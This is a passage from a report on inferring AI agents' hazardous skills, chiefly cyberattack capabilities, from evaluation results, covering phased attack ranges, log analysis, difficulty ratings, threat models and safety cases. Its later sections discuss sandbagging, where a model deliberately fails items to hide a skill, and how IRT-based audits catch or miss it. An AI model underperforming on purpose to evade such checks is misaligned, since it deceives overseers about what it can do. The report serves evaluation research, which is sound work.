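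| Passes phase three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the conjunctive rule, the eight possible profiles form four groups, one for each point where the agent can stop and one for completing the operation. All four profiles without skill 1 predict the same failure. In general, a chain of K phases sorts 2ᴷ profiles into K + 1 groups. If each of the nine milestones in The Last Ones required one new skill, there would be 512 profiles in ten groups, and half of the profiles would predict failure at the first milestone.

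If agents sometimes get through a hard phase, their runs provide some evidence about later phases, but often very little. Suppose an agent attempts a three-phase operation ten times. Eight runs pass phase one, two of those pass phase two, and both of those pass phase three.

| Phase | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
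| Two | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| Three | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 to 1.00 |
| Whole operation | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.56 |

The overall rate is the product of the three conditional rates, 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2. Phase two looks like the main obstacle. Phase three looks perfect, but two successes are also compatible with a true pass rate of only 16%. This uncertainty matters if someone might remove the obstacle at phase two, because the agent would then complete 80% of its attempts if phase three's true pass rate is 100%, but only about 13% if it is 16%.

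The two runs that reached phase three may also be unusual. Suppose half of the runs that enter phase two have a thorough plan, and these pass phase two 50% of the time and phase three 90% of the time. The other half have a careless plan and never pass phase two, but would pass phase three 30% of the time if they reached it. The evaluator would then observe a pass rate of about 90% in phase three, although the rate would be 60% if every run that entered phase two reached phase three.

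A token limit can also make a phase's pass rate uncertain. If three of the six runs that stopped in phase two ran out of tokens, they might have passed it with a larger budget. The pass rate for phase two would then lie somewhere between 2 of 8 and 5 of 8. Excluding the three interrupted runs gives 2 of 5, but this is probably too favorable, because runs that use up their budget in a phase tend to be those in which the system was performing poorly. Evaluators should therefore record why each run ended as well as where it ended.

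### Getting evidence about later phases

An evaluator who wants to know about phase three can start some runs there. If ten such runs all passed, the lower end of the interval would rise from 0.16 to 0.69. At the rates in the example, the evaluator would need about 50 runs of the full operation to get ten attempts at phase three.

To start a run midway, the evaluator must recreate the state the earlier phases would have produced, including what the agent would have learned about the network. A short, accurate briefing could make phase three easier than it would be after a long run full of false leads. Leaving out information the agent would normally have discovered would make the phase harder. The evaluator can check for these effects by starting some runs from the saved states of runs that reached phase three unaided and comparing the pass rates.

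In the AISI ranges, the agent starts partway through the attack, with access to the network, so the results contain no evidence about initial access. They also contain hardly any evidence about avoiding detection, because the ranges have no active defenders and AISI does not penalize actions that would set off an alert. AISI plans to add defended ranges. If an agent did much worse on the same steps with defenders present, that would be evidence that it is weak at avoiding detection, even if no one had tested that skill alone.

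The evaluator can also start every run at the beginning and supply the result of a step when the agent gets stuck, as in the STaD experiments on mathematics questions. In the example, the evaluator would help two runs past phase one and then help any that got stuck in phase two. All ten would attempt phase three, and most would have their own notes from the earlier phases. The results need separate columns for runs with and without help. An agent that passes phase three after help has shown the skill for that phase, but it has not completed the operation. Help can also reveal more than intended, for example if the supplied result shows which part of the network matters.

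Isolated challenges cost less to run, are easier to score, and can cover many more versions of a skill. But they omit the surroundings in which an agent would have to use the skill, and an agent may have every skill separately and still fail to combine them. GPT-5.5's results on long self-contained tasks contrast with its results on The Last Ones, which is a reason not to use isolated results alone, although the two tests may also require partly different skills.

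| Source of evidence | Attempts at phase three in the example | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full runs | 2 | Too few attempts, possibly from unusual runs |
| Ten runs that start in phase three | 10 | Recreated state may be too easy or too hard |
| Ten full runs with help when stuck | 10 | Help may reveal more than the missing result |
| Isolated challenges | As many as the evaluator writes | Task differs from the phase as it occurs in the operation |

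### Reading the logs

Evaluators can read an agent's logs to find out why it passed or failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects examples of misleading pass-or-fail results. Some agents passed cyber challenges by finding the answers in online blog posts. Others failed because a tool did not work, the scoring contained an error, or the model refused the task. Refusals are especially relevant here, because a model that declines to carry out an attack phase would receive the same score as one that cannot do it.

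Their own case study examines an airline customer-service test with 50 tasks. They used language models to search the logs, checked the results by hand, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 tasks. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, on average across 13 agents. An evaluator who had estimated skills from the original results would have mistaken many faults in the test for weaknesses in the agents.

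Logs also show partial success, such as an agent that finds the information it needs but makes an error when using it. They cannot show how an agent would have handled a phase it never reached. Logs also need interpretation, and for runs of millions of tokens, a language model usually does this using written criteria. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the model's labels against human labels on logs that were not used to write the criteria. They also advise against causal claims, such as that a certain habit makes runs fail, unless an experiment supports them.

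Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, used logs to look for bottlenecks in two simulated attacks. The study, published in September 2026 by researchers at Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, tested six models that were mostly a generation or more old. A human expert had solved both scenarios and divided them into nine and ten subtasks. The agents worked in three modes:

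- The expert supplied the subtasks and the criteria for completing each one.
- The model received the goal and wrote its own subtasks.
- The model received the goal, explored the network itself and decided what to do in what order.

Where the expert's subtasks made the runs comparable, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations each model's tokens, attempts and time for a subtask were above the average across models, and added up the positive values. For example, a model with +1.5 for tokens, +0.5 for attempts and −1 for time would score 2.0. A high score means that the model used unusually many tokens or attempts, or took unusually long, on that subtask. If all the models needed the same amounts, none would get a positive score, so the measure cannot identify a weakness that they share.

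The researchers left the score blank for any subtask that an agent never reached. In the second scenario, no agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks. Zeros would have suggested that the agents had no difficulty with these subtasks, when there was no evidence about them.

Five language models then read the full log of the best run for each combination of model, scenario and mode, and each chose the main cause that limited progress. For the four models with the most complete results, the most common choices were:

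| Who planned the attack | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | Carrying out actions (three models), tie with planning (one) | Planning (two), recovering from failure (one), tie between them (one) |
| The model, from the goal | Planning (all four) | Carrying out actions (three), tie with planning (one) |
| The model, after exploring | Planning (two), recovering from failure (one), tie between planning and the test software (one) | Planning (all three with complete results) |

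Comparing the modes is like changing the Q-matrix. When the expert supplies the subtasks, the agent should need less planning, so a model that does well with the expert's plan and badly with its own probably plans poorly. The first scenario fits this pattern. In the second, however, planning was a common problem even with the expert's subtasks, because the agents still had to check whether the conditions for the next action were in place. The Q-matrix row for the second scenario with expert subtasks therefore shouldn't have a zero for planning.

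In each setting, between 72% and 100% of the judgments also listed the test framework or its validator as a contributing cause of failure. The validator, which used the same model as the agent, decided whether a subtask was complete, and it sometimes accepted weak evidence of success. This can make a failure appear in a later phase than the one where it occurred. If the validator in the three-phase example wrongly passed several runs in phase one, they would fail in phase two, and the agent would appear to lack the skill for that phase.

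Lohrasbi and colleagues present their results as diagnoses of selected runs and make no claim about how often each problem occurs. At least four of the five judges agreed in only 12 of the 23 runs used for the table, and no human experts checked the judges' choices. The study also selected the best runs, which excludes the failures that occur earliest. It is more useful for showing what can be learned from logs than for ranking the models' skills.

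### Choosing phases to test and rating their difficulty

An evaluator can decide in advance which phases matter most, instead of waiting to see where agents stop. Google DeepMind researchers did this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). They started from the Cyberattack Chain, a standard model with seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They derived seven typical kinds of attack from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records.

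They then looked for bottlenecks, which in this framework are phases that take human attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise. The Canadian study uses the word differently. The researchers identified these phases from incident data and expert estimates, because AI could change the economics of an attack most by reducing what these phases require. A phase that is hard for people can be easy for an AI system, and vice versa.

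The framework's method for measuring the effect of AI is to test the bottleneck phases and record time, success rate and the expertise a user still needs. Testing phases separately avoids the hidden-skill problem, since failure in one phase does not prevent a test of the next. It has the same drawback as all isolated tests, and estimating the cost of a whole attack also requires assuming that success in separate tests carries over to a continuous operation.

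The framework's first results are now mainly of historical interest. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluations at the time concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected phases such as reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, where they thought AI had significant potential. By April 2026, the earlier Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, though these are different tasks from the framework's 50.

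Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations for AI developers, rates the demands of every step before testing any model. Its method, which Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents as version 0.5, distinguishes six capabilities:

- vulnerability research
- exploit development
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
- operational security, or avoiding detection
- social engineering
- planning and orchestration

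The evaluators divide a scenario into steps, each ideally depending mainly on one capability. They then use written scales to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each step demands of the first five capabilities. The result resembles a Q-matrix with graded demand levels, as in ADeLe, but for the steps of an operation. The ratings describe difficulty for people. Steps rated below 4 are suitable for newcomers, and those rated 9 or above are suitable for the best specialists.

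A step's overall difficulty combines the five ratings c as

step score = ln(Σ eᶜ − 4).

The 4 in the formula keeps capabilities rated 0 from adding to the score. The highest rating gets the most weight. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, and a step with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7. The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score, with the number of steps minus one in place of the 4. Planning gets one rating for the whole scenario, and a fifth of that rating is added at the end.

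Irregular's worked example is a published ten-step imitation of operations by APT29, a group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The two hardest steps, lateral movement (3.4) and collection with exfiltration (3.0), are at newcomer level. The scenario as a whole scores 5.4, in the range for experienced researchers. Of this, 0.84 comes from planning and the rest from the combined steps.

The formula can therefore give a long series of easy steps a high score. By the same calculation, 32 steps that each score 3.0 would together score 6.4 before planning is added. Testing is needed to show whether this matches the actual difficulty, and the result may differ between people and AI systems. A person who can do each step easily may find a long operation mostly tedious, while an agent with a small chance of error at each step may rarely finish it.

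SOLVE+ rates tasks, so an evaluator has to combine its ratings with a system's results to learn about the system. They could group the attempted steps by their rating for one capability and see how the pass rate changes with that rating. This is harder for operational security, which usually appears with another capability, so isolating it requires comparing similar steps with different levels of defense. It is also harder for planning, which has the same rating throughout a scenario. Results from one scenario cannot distinguish poor planning from anything else that lowers performance on every step, so the evaluator would need several scenarios with similar steps but different planning demands.

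## Using inferred skills to judge a hazard

To judge whether a system is dangerous, an evaluator needs a *threat model* as well as a skill profile. A threat model describes who might cause a particular harm, how they would do it and what skills it would take. There is usually more than one way to cause a harm, so a threat model can list several sets of skills, each sufficient to cause it. The evaluator then checks whether the system has every skill in at least one set.

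### Checking for a complete set

Suppose a harm requires skill W, together with either X or both Y and Z:

| Skills the system has | Missing from the set W, X | Missing from the set W, Y, Z | Can cause the harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | Nothing | Y and Z | Yes |
| W and Y | X | Z | No |
| X, Y and Z | W | W | No |

The first system has two of the four skills and is dangerous, while the third has three and is not, so counting skills would rank them in the wrong order. To conclude that a system cannot cause the harm alone, the evaluator must show that it lacks at least one skill from every set. Showing that it lacks W is enough. If it may have W, the evaluator must show that it lacks X and at least one of Y and Z.

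The hazard also depends on the user's skills. The third system is as dangerous as the first if its user already has W. The evaluator therefore needs a separate list of skill sets for each kind of user, leaving out the skills that the user can supply.

If the profile is uncertain, the evaluator should add up the probabilities of all the profiles that contain a complete set. Multiplying the probabilities of single skills can give a very different answer. In the running example, the system that failed every task was left with four possible profiles, "none", "R only", "U only" and "M only", at 25% each. If a harm required both R and U, the probability that this system could cause it would be practically zero, because a system with both would have passed the RU items. Multiplying 25% by 25% gives 6%. If the user could supply any two of the three skills, the system would need only one, and the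 probability would be 75%. A report that lists only the probability of each skill doesn't give enough information for either calculation.

### Turning results into capability levels

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) applies the same idea to graded skills. For each capability, the evaluator runs several tasks at each difficulty level, repeats each task several times, and plots the success rate against difficulty. The capability level is the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a preset threshold, such as 10%. A threat model then lists combinations of minimum levels, and a system poses the risk if it meets all the minimums in any one combination.

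Suppose a system succeeds in 95%, 80%, 40%, 12% and 2% of attempts at difficulty levels 1 to 5. Its capability level is about 4.2 with a threshold of 10%, and about 2.8 with the 50% threshold used in ADeLe. The lower threshold makes sense for a hazard because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Retrying doesn't help if the system always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never the others, so the evaluator should check whether the successes are spread across tasks.

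Irregular requires tasks with clear capability requirements. On composite tasks, the success rate for one capability can fall because the harder tasks also demand more of another. The system's level in the first capability would then be underestimated, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Replacing a cut-off with probabilities

A strict minimum treats a system just below it as safe and one just above it as dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI developers' published cyber thresholds for this. It also criticizes their use of undefined terms, such as "meaningful" uplift, and their comparisons with earlier AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI.

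Their alternative is a Bayesian network. Each node is a variable with a few possible states, such as the quality of the messages a system can write, and arrows show which variables influence others. For each node, the analyst specifies how likely each state is, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence arrives about one node, the software updates the probabilities of all the others.

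Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain information or access. They start with a general threshold, that AI shifts attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, and break it into variables such as realistic content, targeting, automation and volume. Evidence for these can come from capability tests, reports of real attacks and expert judgment. For example, they cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues (2024) in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-automated messages, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary messages.

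An inferred skill can be a node in such a network. With invented numbers, suppose a system has a 25% probability of having a certain skill, and an operation succeeds 40% of the time with the skill and 4% without it. The overall chance of success is

0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 13%.

Learning whether the system has the skill would raise this figure to 40% if it does or lower it to 4% if it doesn't, so the skill is worth testing. If better defenses halved both success rates, the overall chance of success would fall to 6.5%, even if the evaluator learned nothing more about the system. If the operation succeeded, the probability that the system has the skill would rise from 25% to 77%.

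The result is only as reliable as the network's numbers and structure. Entering R, U and M as independent nodes would repeat the mistake of multiplying 25% by 25%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Networks with only "success" and "failure" states also leave out partial successes. The network cannot determine how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

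### When safeguards are worth their cost

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that in safety research, overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They don't say how much worse, so suppose that missing a dangerous skill costs 20 times as much as an unnecessary safeguard. If p is the probability that the system has the skill, the expected cost is 20p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. The two are equal when

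20p = 1 − p, or p = 1/21,

which is about 5%. Above that, safeguards are the cheaper choice. (This assumes that they fully prevent the harm. If they prevented only half of it, the break-even point would be 1/11, or about 9%.)

Suppose now that the harm requires M, and that the system or its user can supply everything else it requires. If the composite tasks leave a 25% probability that the system has M, the expected loss is 5 without safeguards and 0.75 with them. Safeguards are therefore justified even though the tasks don't settle whether the system has M.

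The evaluator could also test M directly. If the system passes, safeguards are necessary. If it fails, the right decision depends on how often the test misses a system that has the skill:

| Share of skilled systems the test misses | Probability of the skill after a failure | Safeguards after a failure | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | No | 0.75 |
| 5% | 1.6% | No | 0.50 |
| 10% | 3.2% | No | 0.25 |
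| 15% | 4.8% | Either | 0 |
| 20% | 6.3% | Yes | 0 |

The last column shows how much the test reduces the expected loss, where one unnecessary safeguard counts as a loss of 1. A test that misses 20% of skilled systems has no value for this decision, because the evaluator would keep the safeguards whatever the result. The calculation assumes that systems without the skill never pass.

The 25% depends on the starting assumption that half of all systems have each skill. If the evaluator had initially believed that fewer than 13% of systems have M, the same failures would have left the probability of M below 5%, and using no safeguards would have been the better choice by the same calculation. The failures make M less likely because they practically rule out every profile with two or more skills, but they don't distinguish among the other four profiles, whose relative probabilities still come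 from the starting assumption. The report should therefore state that assumption and the reasons for it.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If a system passes a task that it could not have passed by luck or a shortcut, it has the skills the task requires. A failure is much weaker evidence that a skill is missing. Even 29 failures in 29 independent attempts show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 failures in 299 attempts. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that when a study of how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks finds "no significant difference", this does not establish safety. They recommend that researchers test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

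More attempts don't help if something about the test prevents the system from showing the skill. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities but not an upper bound. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one type in a benchmark. When other researchers gave it better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work), it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system might acquire a missing component skill from material in its prompt. A zero in a skill profile therefore means only that the system didn't show the skill under the conditions of the test.

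The reason for a failure affects what the profile gets wrong:

- Weak elicitation, meaning poor prompts, tools or scaffolding, can make a system appear to lack whichever skills depend on them.
- A small compute budget mainly hides the skills that a long task needs late, as in the cyber ranges.
- Refusals are concentrated on hazardous items, so a system that declines them may appear to lack exactly the skills the evaluator is worried about. The evaluator should count refusals separately from failures and, if possible, test a version of the model without safety training.
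- A system may also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call *sandbagging*.

Sandbagging is the hardest of these to detect from a profile. Suppose a system has R, U and M but deliberately fails every item that requires M. It passes RU items and fails the other two kinds, just like System A, which really lacks M. The evaluator would notice something wrong only if the system sandbagged inconsistently, for example by failing RM items but passing the other two kinds, which no skill profile predicts.

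### Auditing unusual answers

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of inconsistency to audit models. The study covers 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions, and its senior authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. It measures safe behavior rather than capability. A "correct" answer may be a refusal of a harmful request, a truthful statement or a helpful reply to a harmless request that looks harmful. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model could carry out the harm.

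The researchers estimated every model's position on a single scale for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but stress that these names summarize which benchmarks go together and still need validation. Models' positions on two benchmarks of harmful requests correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests, so averaging all the scores would partly cancel out the differences between models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise treats safety benchmarks as covering varied kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence.

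For the audit, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be more cautious than usual, either throughout a test or in only parts of it, and then checked whether each model's answers fitted its estimated position. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an unusual pattern even if its total is ordinary. When set to wrongly flag 10% of normal models, the check caught at least 90% of the models that changed their behavior in only parts of the test. It caught only 35% of those that changed it throughout, because a model that is equally cautious everywhere looks like a stricter model. Comparing results with the model's earlier ones caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout, and the two checks together caught between 94% and 97%.

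These rates may not carry over to hidden capabilities. The models were following an instruction to be cautious, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch. A flag is weak evidence by itself. If one system in 100 underperformed selectively, and a check caught 90% of these but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, only one flag in 12 would be correct. A flag is a good reason to examine the system more closely, but its absence is not evidence that the system lacks a skill.

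### Testing an inability argument

Developers who want to release a model may argue that it is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Their main example is the claim that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The argument goes from the overall risk to specific risk models, then to proxy tasks that stand in for the real activity, and finally to test results. Inferred skills could support some of its steps better than others:

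| Step in the argument | What inferred skills can contribute | What the step still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Failing the easiest risk models makes harder ones unlikely | Evidence of whether the system's skills are uneven | Threat modeling by experts |
| The proxy tasks represent the real activity | A Q-matrix that shows which required skills the tasks cover | Evidence that results predict real performance |
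| The pass marks match levels of human attacker | Nothing | Tests of people at those levels |
| The model scored below the pass marks | Nothing | A direct test |
| The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | Warning signs, such as results that no profile predicts | Better tools, fine-tuning and independent review |

The first step assumes that a system that can't do easy things can't do hard ones either, so it depends on something like the prerequisites discussed earlier. But a system with uneven skills could fail the simplest scenario because it lacks one skill, and still be useful in a harder scenario that doesn't require that skill. Revealing such cases through a skill profile is probably the best use of inferred skills in the template.

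The second step has a similar weakness. The template uses one set of tasks for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them, and treats these sets as adequate proxies if falling short on either means that the risk model is of no concern. This is reasonable if the attacker relies on the AI model for both. But an attacker who can already exploit vulnerabilities only needs help finding them, so falling short on the exploitation tasks alone would not support an inability claim for that attacker.

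The last step of the argument depends most on the absence of evidence that the model has a skill. Goemans and colleagues consider two reasons a model might not show a skill it has, ordinary under-elicitation and sandbagging, and recommend fine-tuning the model on examples of the task to address both. They note that this might not work, for example if attackers have better training data than the evaluators. In 2024, they considered it very unlikely that frontier models could sandbag. By 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues listed possible sandbagging among the reasons benchmark scores are hard to trust.

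In the template, each claim is either established or not. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could assign probabilities, and inferred skills would fit well into such a version. But if the argument depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. The 20-to-1 cost ratio would suggest a chance of roughly 95%, which requires about 99% for each claim. If one claim is false, the model may still lack the capability, but the argument no longer shows that it does.

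### Precursor capabilities as early warnings

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that developers' safety policies track *precursory capabilities*, the smaller skills a system needs before it can have a dangerous capability. Reaching a precursor would cross a "penultimate" red line and trigger precautions before the dangerous capability arrives. He recommends that standards bodies agree on a list of precursors so that outsiders can compare companies and check whether they keep their commitments.

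In the earlier threat model, only W meets this definition, because it belongs to both sufficient sets. A system with W can cause the harm using either X or the combination of Y and Z, so an evaluator who watched only for X could miss the second route. Tracking all four skills is still useful, because a system with W and Y needs only one more skill to complete either set.

Composite tasks give poor early warning under the conjunctive rule because the pass rate rises only when the system acquires the last required skill, and by then it has the dangerous combination. To detect each skill as the system acquires it, the evaluator needs isolated tests, scores for intermediate steps, or tasks on which having only some of the skills improves the score.

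Even good tests of precursors may not give developers enough time to react. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the warning can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the time between evaluations, or both may appear together because the same improvement produces them. Better scaffolding, for example, could supply several missing skills at once. A precursor is therefore a useful reason to add precautions, but its absence should not reassure a developer for long.

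### For and against inferring hazardous skills

The main argument for inference is that it can spare evaluators from building a dangerous test. Vaccaro and colleagues explain that testing people on seriously harmful tasks raises ethical and security concerns, so researchers use safer proxies. Inference also lets evaluators reuse existing results, which helps outsiders who cannot run their own tests. A system that passes a composite task also demonstrates that it can use the skills together, which isolated tests do not show.

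Proxies may predict the real task poorly, though. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before applying it to more distant ones. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient standard, which could leave nearly three-quarters of the variation in results unexplained. Inferring skills also requires assumptions about the Q-matrix and the rule for combining skills, and nobody seems to have checked the method against withheld single-skill tests on frontier systems. A detailed Q-matrix for a dangerous operation could also be sensitive, since it would list what an attacker needs. The threat model may also omit a way of causing the harm, and then even a perfect skill profile would give false reassurance.

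These objections are much stronger against using inference to rule out a skill than against using it to justify precautions. If failing to safeguard a dangerous system is 20 times as bad as adding safeguards, an evaluator needs only a little more than 5% confidence that a system can complete a dangerous set to add them, but more than 95% confidence that it cannot to leave them out. Inference from composite tasks can often provide the first level of confidence but will rarely provide the second.

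Inference can also reduce the number of dangerous tests that evaluators have to build. In the example with two sufficient sets, they could start with W, because convincingly showing that the system lacks W would rule out both sets. If the system has W, they should test for X next, because X alone would complete a set. If a necessary test is too dangerous to build, evaluators should assume that the system has the skill unless there is other strong evidence that it doesn't.
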